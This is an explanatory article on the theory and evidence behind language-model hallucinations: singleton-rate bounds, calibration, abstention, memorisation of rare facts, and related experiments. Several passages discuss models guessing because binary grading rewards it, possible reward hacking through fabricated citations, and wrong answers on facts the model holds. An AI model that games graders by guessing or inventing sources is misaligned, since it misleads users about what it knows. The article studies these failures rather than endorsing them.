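# Which false answers from language models are unavoidable, and which come from how the models are trained

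## What it means for a false answer to be unavoidable or incentivised

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, generate text a word or part of a word at a time, using probabilities learned from an enormous body of writing. Some of their output is false but plausible, and as fluent, specific and confident as the rest. Researchers usually call such output a hallucination, and "false answer" is a plainer name for it. They disagree about where false answers come from and how many of them better training could remove.

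### The birthday test

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, in May 2025. Their prompt asked for the day and month only if the model knew them. In three attempts, the model output 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

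Three tries at one question are too few to measure how often a model errs, but they show two conditions that together produced the false answers. The model lacked the fact, since a model that had firmly stored the date would be unlikely to give three different ones. It also answered anyway, although the prompt allowed it not to. It could have avoided a false answer if it had known the date, or if it had replied "I don't know", which is called abstention.

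The two conditions can vary separately. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's plain-language account of the same research, compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%, so on the usual measure they look about equally knowledgeable. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and abstained on 1%, while the newer model was wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. Put differently, when o4-mini failed to give the right answer it gave a wrong one 99% of the time; for its successor the figure was a third. (The comparison is not perfectly clean. The two models differ in more than their willingness to guess, and some of o4-mini's correct answers were presumably lucky.)

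Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a benchmark around this split. It reports a model's accuracy and its "hallucination rate", which is how often the model guesses wrongly when it does not know the answer. On *All evaluations*, the leaderboard kept by Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but a different model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate.

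### Where the two conditions come from

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then uses examples, human preferences or rewards to turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions.

In ordinary writing, a sentence that begins "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" continues with a date, and almost never with an admission that the writer doesn't know it. A base model that predicts text well will therefore put nearly all its probability on dates when given those words. If the right date was missing from the training text, the model has no basis for favouring any date, so it spreads the probability across the days of the year. A continuation sampled from that distribution will be a specific date, and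 it will be wrong about 364 times in 365.

The base model can give a false date and still be calibrated, which means that its probabilities match actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. Similarly, the base model gives each date a 1 in 365 chance, and each date is right about that often. However, the reader sees only the date and not the probability, which would show how uncertain the answer is.

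Post-training can teach an assistant to abstain when it is unsure. A model's answering policy is the rule for whether it answers or abstains at a given level of confidence, and it may come from training or from an instruction in the prompt. In the birthday test, the prompt set a strict policy, but the model did not follow it, even though it was already an assistant. Kalai and colleagues blame binary grading, which most tests use. It gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

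Birthdays are a good test because they are arbitrary facts. They follow no pattern, so a model can know them only if it has seen them. OpenAI compares this to an image classifier, which can learn to tell cats from dogs given enough labelled photos but can't learn to identify a pet's birthday from any number of them. Spelling follows patterns, as the differences between cats and dogs do, and base models seldom misspell. Other errors don't involve arbitrary facts. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, even though the question contains all the information needed. The same company's R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spells the word letter by letter and counts one.

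### Unavoidable, given what?

False answers are irreducible error if no training on the given data, within the given memory, can remove them without also making the model withhold true answers. They are incentive-driven error if they would disappear when the reward for answering changed but the data and memory stayed the same.

Suppose a model guesses the birthdays of 365 strangers it has read nothing about. It will get about one right and 364 wrong. Abstaining on such questions would prevent the 364 errors and lose only one correct guess, so for practical purposes these errors are incentive-driven. Now suppose a calibrated model answers 100 questions on which it has weak information and is 60% confident. It will get about 60 right and 40 wrong, with no way to tell which are which. These 40 errors are irreducible because the model could avoid them only by abstaining on all 100 questions,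 which would also lose the 60 correct answers.

The categories overlap, however. A grader who penalised errors severely enough would make the model abstain on all 100 questions, so changing the reward can remove even the 40 false answers. "Irreducible" errors can therefore be removed, but only by giving up correct answers too. Much of the dispute over whether false answers are "inevitable" depends on this distinction.

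Calling a false answer unavoidable means little until one says what stays fixed, most obviously the data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the kind of data matters as well as the amount. In Young's example, a hidden coin has already landed. A learner can gather unlimited observations in one place, where the results are unrelated to the coin, but will be asked about another place, where the result is how the coin landed. A million observations from the first place leave the learner's uncertainty unchanged, while a single observation from the second removes it. Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on what sort of data one can collect. For a stranger's birthday, more web pages of the usual kind may not help, but one look at a civil register may settle the answer.

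We can also judge whether an error was avoidable by taking the model and its memory as given. The miscounted letters were unavoidable, or nearly so, for DeepSeek-V3 answering immediately, but avoidable for R1. Book and article references are a harder case. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that publications tend to appear many times in training text, on personal pages, CVs and reference lists, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. They suspect the cause is how neural networks store such information, since a plain database filled from the same text would be more reliable.

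Whether false answers are unavoidable also depends on the training objective. It is easy to build a system that never errs by having it answer "I don't know" to everything. Kalai and colleagues describe another that is almost as easy to build, a database of questions and answers joined to a calculator, which abstains on anything it cannot look up or compute. Neither system would be good at predicting ordinary text, which is what pretraining rewards. The lower bound that Kalai and colleagues derive on the error rate, from the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, therefore holds for models that fit their training text well. They state that false answers are inevitable only for base models.

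The last factor is a requirement that the model answer every question. Some questions have no findable answer, so no model will ever be 100% accurate on everything people ask. OpenAI accepts this but denies that false answers are inevitable, because a model can abstain. The two claims are consistent, since the limit on accuracy makes false answers unavoidable only when the model isn't allowed to abstain.

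### A birthday is not a coin flip

Statisticians have long used "irreducible error" in a different sense, to mean noise in the outcome itself that even a perfect predictor could not predict. The nearest term in machine learning is aleatoric uncertainty. Its counterpart, epistemic uncertainty, comes from a lack of knowledge.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use a coin and a word to contrast uncertainty due to chance with uncertainty due to missing knowledge. Nobody can predict a fair coin toss with better than even odds. Someone who speaks no Swahili and learns that "kichwa" means either "head" or "tail" also has even odds of guessing correctly, but a dictionary would remove that uncertainty. A birthday is like the word. A model that has not encountered the date has no basis for favouring any of the 365 days, but the date has been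 fixed since the person was born, and the family knows it.

Kalai and colleagues class uncertainty about unseen birthdays as epistemic, which textbooks define as the reducible kind. Yet the theory of language models treats the resulting errors as irreducible. Both usages make sense, because the textbook definition allows the learner to get more information, while the theorems about language models apply to a fixed set of training data.

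Whether something counts as noise can also depend on how it is described. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the example of a die, which obeys mechanics and is random only relative to a description too coarse to follow its motion. The paper makes an exception for fundamental physics, where some randomness may belong to the theory itself. Hüllermeier and Waegeman similarly show that two classes of objects that overlap too much to tell apart on one measurement can be clearly separated when a second is added.

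### One wrong date, several causes

The cause of a false answer matters because people treat such answers as evidence about the model. A misaligned model pursues something other than what its users want, but a made-up birthday doesn't by itself show misalignment, because the same wrong date can have different causes. The model may lack the information. It may have a habit of guessing that training rewarded, which is closer to misalignment because the user asked for a date only if the model knew it. Or it may have had information indicating that the date was wrong when it produced it. A statement that contradicts what the model itself represents as true is a knowing falsehood, which would be the most worrying of the three.

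*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) draws a related distinction between false answers a model gives because it has learned too little and those it gives because it has learned false claims from its training text. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (it is 152,643) because it had not learned multiplication well enough. The largest version of GPT-3 warned that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck because it had learned this from text written by people. Lin, Hilton and Evans expected bigger models to make fewer errors of the first kind and more of the second. The incentive they described was a reward for resembling human writing, which differs from a reward for answering when unsure.

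Experimental evidence suggests that errors that look alike can need different remedies. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024), Simhi, Herzig and colleagues asked three small open models trivia questions and counted a fact as known if the model produced it in all six attempts. They then changed the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt included an instruction to be factual and precise and one worked example. Depending on the model, the questions and the prompt, the models got between 4% and 24% of known facts wrong in this way. Adding a sentence that asked for factual answers regardless of flaws in the text corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known facts, but never more than about 3% of the errors where the model had lacked the fact.

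*HACK*, a later paper by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), adds the model's certainty as a second dimension and describes errors made despite knowledge as "dishonest". That word seems too strong. When a model answers correctly under one prompt and wrongly under another, the fact is somewhere in the model, but the model may not have represented its wrong answer as false when it gave it. A failure to retrieve the fact would produce much the same pattern.

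### The main positions

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes errors on rarely mentioned facts unavoidable, and that these errors then persist because scoring rewards guesses. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reply that false answers result from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and that only an external check on truth can eliminate them. Other researchers, including Kleinberg and Mullainathan as well as Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, study a more abstract trade-off in which a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or leave out some valid ones. Researchers who focus on memory argue that a model too small to store every fact in its training text will get some of them wrong no matter how it is graded.

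In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tests whether post-training has taught models to fabricate sources because answers with sources look better to a grader who does not check them. Naboulsi notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and reward as causes but do not separate them by experiment. Naboulsi makes no claim about deception and concludes from the experiments that the answer is "possibly, but not proven", because showing that the reward causes the fabrication would require changing the reward during training.

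## The argument that facts seen once must produce errors

Kalai and colleagues tie a base model's error rate to the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. The number of these facts matters, even though the model had a chance to learn them, because it gives an estimate of how much the training text left out, which nobody can count directly.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

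Suppose a reader takes 1,000 sentences from a large body of writing, each giving somebody's birthday. Famous people appear repeatedly, but 200 of the sentences are about people who appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next sentence is about someone new is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

The estimate works because any of the 1,000 sentences could have come last. The last sentence would have introduced a new person only if no other sentence was about that person, which is true of 200 of the 1,000. The next sentence comes from the same source, so it also has about a one-in-five chance of introducing a new person.

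Statisticians call this chance the missing mass. The same missing mass could be spread over thousands of unseen people or billions. The estimate needs no assumption about how often different people come up, and it quickly becomes accurate as the sample grows. Under the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use in their proof, an estimate from a sample of one million has a 99% chance of being within about 0.6 percentage points of the true value.

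*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives two reasons why even a training set the size of the web may contain many facts that appear only once. Where frequencies follow a power law, the share of items that appear exactly once often stays constant as the data grow. Developers also remove duplicates from training text, which can leave a repeated fact appearing only once.

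### Why a calibrated model goes beyond what it has read

Even when the missing mass is large, a model could avoid errors by only repeating things it has read, but Kalai and Vempala show that a calibrated model can't do this. They make the setting as favourable to the model as they can: every training document is true and contains at most one fact, the world does not change, and no prompt misleads the model. Their standard example is a post about what a named person had for lunch, where and why, which nobody can work out from other people's lunches.

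In this argument, calibration applies to whole pieces of information instead of single words. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a probability of one in a billion each also turn up in real text, on average, one time in a billion, and likewise for every other probability. Word-by-word calibration would be too easy to achieve. Old trigram models, which predicted each word from the two before it, had it automatically, yet they mostly produced gibberish.

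Now suppose that 20% of future text will state facts absent from the training data. A calibrated model must then devote about 20% of its own output to statements it has not seen. It has no way of picking out the true ones, because the argument assumes that the training data make every unseen statement equally likely to be true. The argument also assumes that plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. Nearly all of that 20% is therefore false. At 99% confidence, the bound is:

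> rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ plausible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and the share of facts seen once is the number of such facts divided by n. The third term is negligible for lunches, because there are vastly more meals that a person did not eat than meals they did. For birthdays, the term is 300/364, or about 0.82, because everyone has one true birthday and 364 false ones. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the share of facts seen once is higher than 0.82.

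Kalai and Vempala also show that calibration alone need not push the error rate above the share of facts seen once. They describe a model that spreads a probability equal to that share evenly over everything unseen, and the remaining probability evenly over everything seen. It would be useless as a language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated, and its error rate never exceeds that share.

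The argument covers any system that fits the distribution of its training text, including one that doesn't write word by word. It therefore doesn't depend on the transformer design, which Ackermann and Emanuilov blame for false answers.

### From judging a text to writing one

Kalai and colleagues derive a similar bound differently, taking into account prompts and the answer "I don't know". They argue that writing a valid text is at least as hard as recognising one, because a model that writes text also implicitly classifies every text it could have written as valid or invalid.

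To make this precise, they divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and set up an imaginary test. Half the test items are valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in the training distribution. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take the test, because it assigns a probability to every text. It labels a text "valid" if that probability is above one divided by the total number of errors, and "error" otherwise. The theorem is:

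> error rate when writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate on the test − (number of valid texts ÷ number of errors) − δ

The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

The proof is short. The model can misjudge a text in two ways, and each shows up in its writing.

Suppose first that the model accepts an error as valid. If there are a million possible errors, each makes up one two-millionth of the test. The model accepted this error because its probability of writing that error is above one in a million, which is more than twice the error's share of the test.

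Now suppose that it rejects valid texts that make up 30% of real text. These are 15% of the test. Since 30% of real text falls below the threshold, a calibrated model puts 30% of its own output there too. The valid texts below the threshold can account for very little of that output, because each has a probability of at most one in a million and there are few of them compared with the errors. The rest must be errors, and it equals twice the 15%, less the small corrections.

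The theorem covers more than missing facts, because anything that makes validity hard to judge will also produce errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "She lost it and was completely out of", which should continue "her mind", and the same sentence with "He", which should continue "his mind". A trigram model predicts the next word from only the previous two, which are "out of" in both sentences. If the two sentences are equally common and those are the only two continuations, the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. Calibration plays no part, because each sentence has exactly one right answer and the model can't abstain. A model that uses more context avoids these errors, much as R1 avoided the letter-counting errors by spelling the word out, but no change of design helps with a birthday that the training text never mentioned.

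### The theorem for arbitrary facts

To get a numerical result from the reduction, Kalai and colleagues define an idealised world of arbitrary facts. Each prompt, such as a question about one person's birthday, has a single right answer, chosen at random from a fixed set of possibilities and independently of every other answer. Each time the prompt appears in the training text, it is followed by either the right answer or an abstention, with fixed probabilities. A prompt is a singleton if it appears with its answer exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples.

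Whatever algorithm turns the N examples into a model, the theorem states that with at least 99% probability:

> error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In the term 2/m, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has, which is 364 for birthdays, and 2 is the number of valid responses to each prompt (the right answer and "I don't know"). This term is 0.0055 for birthdays. It replaces the term that made Kalai and Vempala's bound useless for birthdays, which was 0.82. The term with N allows for an unlucky sample and shrinks as the data grow, and δ is miscalibration as before.

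The proof first adapts the Good-Turing estimate to exclude abstentions. The singleton rate then approximates the probability that the next prompt is answered in the text but was never answered in the training data.

The key trick, as Kalai and colleagues call it, is to imagine that the answers to unanswered prompts are picked at random only after training has finished. This changes nothing, because the training data contain no information about those answers. By the time they are picked, the model has already accepted or rejected each of the 365 dates. Accepting them all would be wrong about every false date, and rejecting them all would be wrong only about the true one. The test counts the true date as much as all the false dates together, so either policy is wrong half the time, as is any mixture of the two on average.

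The model might still guess right on a few very common prompts, but a very common prompt would almost certainly have appeared in the training data with its answer. The prompts whose answers are missing from the data are therefore individually rare, and luck averages out over them. The misclassification rate is then at least about half the missing mass. The reduction doubles this, so the lower bound on the error rate is the singleton rate minus the corrections.

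### The bound in numbers

If the singleton rate is 0.20, each person has 364 possible wrong dates and the model has no miscalibration, the guaranteed error rate depends on the number of examples, N. With one million examples, the term for an unlucky sample is (35 + 82.9)/1,000, or 0.118, and the guaranteed error rate is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.118, or about 0.08. With 100 million examples, that term falls to 0.015 and the guaranteed error rate rises to about 0.18.

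Kalai and colleagues also prove an upper bound by describing an efficient algorithm that achieves it. The algorithm memorises every answer in the training data. On prompts with no answer there, it abstains as often as the text would and otherwise picks a date at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and with 99% probability its error rate is at most sr − sr/(M + 1) + 13/√N, where M is the largest number of wrong answers to any prompt.

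| Training examples (N) | Every calibrated model errs at least | Some calibrated model errs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | no guarantee | 0.24 |
| 1 million | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 100 million | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 10 billion | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The guarantee is weak for small samples, and below about 330,000 examples it guarantees nothing. This doesn't mean that models trained on less data make fewer errors. Much of the weakness arises because the proof rounds several small terms up into a single expression. Without that rounding, the proof's intermediate steps give a guarantee of about 0.155 at one million examples.

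The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in training, divided by the number of training examples and not by the number of distinct facts. If 20 people's birthdays appear once each and 80 people's appear ten times each, a fifth of the facts are singletons, but the singleton rate is 20 out of 820, or 2.4%. The error rate in the theorem is also weighted by how often each prompt comes up. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, which is easy to misread as a claim about distinct facts.

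The theorem also assumes that people ask about things in the same proportions as the training text discusses them. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and suggest that real error rates may be even higher, but that depends on what users ask. They will see more errors than the bound implies if they ask about their neighbours, and fewer if they mostly ask for celebrities' birthdays.

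Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem either. The theorem already covers text with many abstentions. These reflect what the writers didn't know, and a model that imitates them will abstain about as often as the writers did, whether or not it has seen the answer.

### Simulations with film facts

Outsiders can rarely see commercial models' training data, so tests of the theory use small models or small training sets. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, built a training set from the film database IMDb. Each fact was a row of six items: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They copied some facts many times and others only a few, following several statistical distributions, to control how many facts would appear just once. In the first version of the study, they started with 20,000 facts and sampled 5,000 training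 examples. They then trained a bigram model, which picks each item based only on the one before, and used it to generate 5,000 new rows. They counted any new row not in the full list of facts as false.

In the 2026 revision, which uses 10,000 facts, the share of false rows rose from about 0% to about 50% as the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%. The increase fits the theory. The calibration term makes a large difference, because when every fact was seen once, a calibrated model would have been wrong nearly all the time. The bigram model was wrong only about half the time, so the bound implies that it was badly miscalibrated.

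Some of the bigram model's errors had another cause. It chooses the year based only on the genre, so it can get the year wrong even for a film in its training data. Miao and Kearns found that models that used more context made fewer errors when other things were equal, which suggests that the bigram model's short context contributed to its errors.

Their second experiment changed the model's calibration but kept the share of once-seen facts in the data the same. They counted some training examples one extra time when computing the model's probabilities. This made the model less calibrated and cut false rows by up to 40%. They conclude that developers may be removing duplicates too aggressively. The extra counts reduce false rows because they make the model more likely to repeat its training examples, so it produces fewer new rows, most of which are false.

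### What a model gains by giving up calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine whether a model could avoid errors by being miscalibrated in the right way, given that miscalibration lowers the bound. Working within Kalai and Vempala's framework, they define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. Anyone with the data can measure this rate. Since the training data are all true, every false statement a model produces is new. They prove that, with high probability, almost all of the new statements a model produces are also false, whether or not the model is calibrated.

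Suppose there are at least a million unseen statements for every true one. Then with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the new statements a model produces are false. A model that spreads its probability widely over unseen statements will mostly produce falsehoods, because nearly all of those statements are false. A model that concentrates its probability on a few has no basis for choosing them, so it will almost certainly choose false ones. Within the framework, a model can avoid these errors completely only if it never says anything new.

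Das and Srivastava also restate their result in terms of missing mass, but that version is much weaker. It divides the missing mass by one more than the maximum number of facts in the world, which gives a number close to zero if there are millions of facts.

In a rerun of the film experiment, the innovation rate and the error rate were identical. Another experiment used small models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. People and four language models judged whether each generated text could be a review, and their rejections closely tracked the innovation rate. However, they judged whether a text read like a review, not whether it was true, so this experiment supports a looser claim than the theorem makes.

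The framework counts a statement as true only if the source of the training data might contain it. For a model trained on samples from Wikipedia, a true sentence that Wikipedia would never contain therefore counts as false. This simplification is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, where new guesses are nearly always wrong, but poor where the training data contain patterns, because a model can then say something new that is correct.

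Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that Kalai and Vempala's assumptions leave practically no room for a model to discover anything. They instead assume a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible but don't settle. If every statement on the frontier has an even chance of being true, a model will on average produce one falsehood there for each discovery. If the chance is one in ten, it will average nine falsehoods per discovery. In their theory, the share of facts seen once limits how many discoveries a nearly calibrated model can make, just as it sets a minimum for errors in Kalai and Vempala's.

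They tested this by training two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose chemical formulas with given properties and to propose edits to DNA sequences. They varied the share of once-seen examples from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. For the materials task, the test formulas first appeared in a public database after the snapshot used for training, and only an exact match counted as a discovery. A higher share of once-seen examples led to more discoveries in both fields and with both models. When gpt-oss-20b was tested on held-out materials from the same snapshot as its training data, discoveries and false proposals rose together.

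The trend persisted when Uzunoglu and colleagues kept the number of different chemical systems fixed, so greater variety alone doesn't explain it. The trend disappeared when they trained the model on the same data three or five times. In those runs, calibration error grew with the share of once-seen examples and discoveries stayed roughly flat, as a theory with a calibration term predicts.

The materials experiment differs from the theory in what it counts as seen once. The theory counts individual statements, while the experiment counted chemical systems, which are sets of elements such as hydrogen and oxygen. Water and hydrogen peroxide belong to the same system, so a formula could appear only once in the training data without its system counting as seen once. The experiment therefore shows that spreading examples thinly over many systems helps discovery, which is related to the theorem's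 claim but not the same.

### Why text prediction favours calibration

The theorem allows an error-free model that always abstains, because that model is extremely miscalibrated. If every birthday question in the training text is followed by an answer, the model's δ is 1, the highest possible value.

A more useful model that gives the answers it has seen and abstains on every other prompt would also make no errors. In the worked example, its miscalibration δ would be about 0.20, the same as the singleton rate, because it abstains exactly when real text would have supplied an answer it never saw. Subtracting δ from the singleton rate then leaves no guaranteed errors. So the theorem does not exclude a model that answers everything it has learned and never states a falsehood, unless that model is calibrated.

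Pretraining works against a model that abstains. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose the training text gives a stranger's birthday. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates incurs a penalty of ln 365, or about 5.9. A model that puts 99% of its probability on "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the dates incurs ln 36,500, or about 10.5. The model that abstains therefore incurs a much larger penalty, even though the other would nearly always state a false date.

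Kalai and colleagues give a more general argument. Suppose 70% of a model's output lies above the threshold in their test, but only 60% of real text does. Now multiply all the probabilities above the threshold by some factor s and rescale everything so that the total is still 1. The average penalty changes by

> −0.6 × ln s + ln(1 + 0.7 × (s − 1))

At s = 1 the slope of this expression is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, which is δ. Because the slope is positive, making s slightly smaller than 1 lowers the penalty. The same holds for any model with a δ above zero, so training that reaches a minimum will bring δ close to zero, provided the model is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment.

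This implies only a weak form of calibration, because it concerns a single threshold. Even a model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a δ of zero. The weak form is still enough for the theorem.

The errors in the theorem therefore have two causes. The model lacks the birthday because of its training data, but it fills the gap with a date because its training objective rewards predicting what a writer would have put there. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as proof that false answers are inevitable, since post-training can reduce them, though it makes the model somewhat less calibrated.

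For birthdays, abstaining gives up few correct answers relative to the errors it prevents, as the example of the 365 strangers showed, so these errors can be reduced even though the theorem guarantees them for calibrated models. On open scientific questions where a guess is as likely to be right as wrong, abstaining on everything unseen would lose one discovery for every error it prevented.

The theorem also weakens the inference from false answers to misalignment. A base model that predicts text well can still complete a stranger's biography with a wrong date, so the error is not evidence that the model has an aim other than predicting text.

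## The argument that rare facts must be memorised

The singleton theorem uses facts seen once to estimate how much the training text left out. A model can answer questions about these facts only if it has stored them. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) proves that a learner that fails to store them is measurably less accurate, even if most of them will almost never come up again.

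Neural networks that classify images and text typically fit 95–100% of their training examples, including oddities and mislabelled ones, even when they get only 50–80% of new examples right. Feldman's explanation is that real data have a long tail of rare cases, and that a learner has to memorise them to do well. Textbooks instead treat such a close fit as overfitting, a fault that good training should prevent.

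The memorisation score of a training example is the probability that a model trained with the example gives the example's label, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. The score can be close to 1 for an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday. It is close to 0 for the spelling of a regular plural, which the model can also learn from thousands of other examples.

### The price of not fitting

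Suppose half of all birthday mentions are of 500 local figures, each with one mention in a thousand, and the other half are of 500,000 strangers, each with one in a million. A learner who reads 1,000 mentions will, on average, see about 184 of the local figures and 500 of the strangers exactly once.

Knowing the 184 local figures' birthdays raises accuracy on future questions by 18.4 percentage points, while knowing the 500 strangers' birthdays raises it by 0.05. But a single mention of a local figure looks just like a single mention of a stranger, so the learner has to memorise all 684 birthdays to gain the 18.4 points.

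Feldman's theorem generalises this calculation:

> expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + sum over ℓ of τ_ℓ × (number of items seen ℓ times that the model gets wrong)

The lowest achievable error is that of the best possible learner with the same data, which still errs on items it has never seen. The weight τ_ℓ (tau) is the average true frequency of an item that appeared ℓ times among n examples. For singletons it is

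> τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] ÷ E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is an item's true frequency and E is an average over the frequencies an item might have. The factor α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance that an item appears exactly once, so τ₁ averages the frequencies with more weight on those likely to produce a singleton. In the birthday example τ₁ is about 0.00027, and multiplying by 684 gives back the 18 points.

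The proof adds up the errors item by item. Each item the model gets wrong lowers its accuracy by that item's frequency. The learner could have avoided errors on items in the data, because their labels were there too, but even the best learner loses some accuracy on items outside the data.

*Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting* (2026) corrects one step of the argument. All the frequencies must add up to one, so an item's expected frequency can depend on the rest of the sample as well as on its own count, and the corrected bound accounts for this. The correction doesn't change the total for a learner that misses all singletons alike, because the differences between individual items average out.

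Feldman also works through a Zipf distribution, in which the tenth most common item is a tenth as common as the first, and the hundredth is a hundredth as common. With 50,000 items, 50,000 examples and ten equally likely labels, about 17% of the examples are singletons. A learner that guesses their labels loses about 7 points of accuracy, on top of the roughly 15% error that no learner can avoid. Training text has this kind of distribution too. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training data of OLMo-2-13B, an open model, and found a Zipf distribution with a long tail.

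A long tail supports the argument only if it includes items that are rare enough to appear once but common enough to come up again. If each person mentioned accounted for only one in a million mentions, memorising all 1,000 would gain only 0.1 points. Feldman proves that failing to memorise adds negligible error when no items have a frequency near 1/n.

The argument also covers mistakes in the data. If the one birthday a learner has seen for somebody is more likely to be right than any other date, the best policy is to memorise it, even though it may be a typo. A learner can therefore give some false answers even when it has learned as well as possible.

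*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) connects this result to Kalai and Vempala's, which uses singletons to estimate how much evidence is missing, not to show that a learner must memorise. In the birthday example, the 684 singletons among 1,000 mentions imply that about 68% of future mentions will concern people the learner has never read about. The best learner can therefore know the answer to about 32% of future questions, while one that ignores singletons can know the answer to only 13%.

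### The test on images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on standard collections of labelled pictures. To estimate each picture's score, they trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets and compared the networks trained with that picture to those trained without it. Measuring the score directly would have meant retraining a network many times without each picture, which comes to millions of runs for a collection of 50,000.

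On ImageNet, about 32% of the training pictures had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The CIFAR-100 result is more telling. Feldman and Zhang looked for memorised training pictures that each strongly affected the model's accuracy on a particular test picture. They found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test pictures, 774 of which were paired with only one training picture. Removing the training pictures in these pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 test pictures from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the overall loss of 2.5 points.

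That is the pattern Feldman's theory predicts, but duplicates explain part of it. The strongest pairs were mostly near-copies or photos from the same series, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. More than 80% of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of these were similar pictures taken separately. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) later applied the theory to language tasks. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cites both studies as support but says it is unclear how far the proofs that memorisation is necessary extend to typical datasets.

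### Keeping whole examples, errors included

Feldman's theorem is about labels, such as a date. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) proves that a learner sometimes has to keep almost entire training examples, even the useless parts.

One task in this argument is a simplified version of predicting text. In an example with 1,000 documents, each document is a random string of 10,000 bits. A training example contains a document's number and a copy of its opening, cut off at a random point, with 10% of the bits flipped by noise. The model later gets another noisy opening from one of the documents and has to predict the next bit. If the model receives 1,000 training examples spread at random over the documents, about 368 documents will appear exactly once.

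For each of those 368, the learner has one corrupted copy. It can't tell which bits the noise flipped, or where the test opening will stop, so any bit might be the one it needs. Brown and colleagues prove that

> bits retained ≥ k × (d + 1)/2 × [h(p) − h(2ε ÷ (s(1 − 2p)²))] − n log₂ N

In this argument, k is the expected number of singletons, d is the length of a document, p is the chance of a flip, n is the number of examples and N is the number of documents. The chance that a test question concerns a singleton is s, here 0.368, and ε is how far the learner's error exceeds the lowest achievable error. The function h gives the average number of bits needed to record whether an event of a given probability happened.

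The bound counts only information about the training copies that cannot be worked out from the true documents, chiefly which bits were flipped. The requirement is large only for learners very close to optimal. In the example, an optimal learner must retain at least 850,000 bits of this information, a learner within 0.1 percentage points of the optimum about 720,000, and one within a full point only about 80,000.

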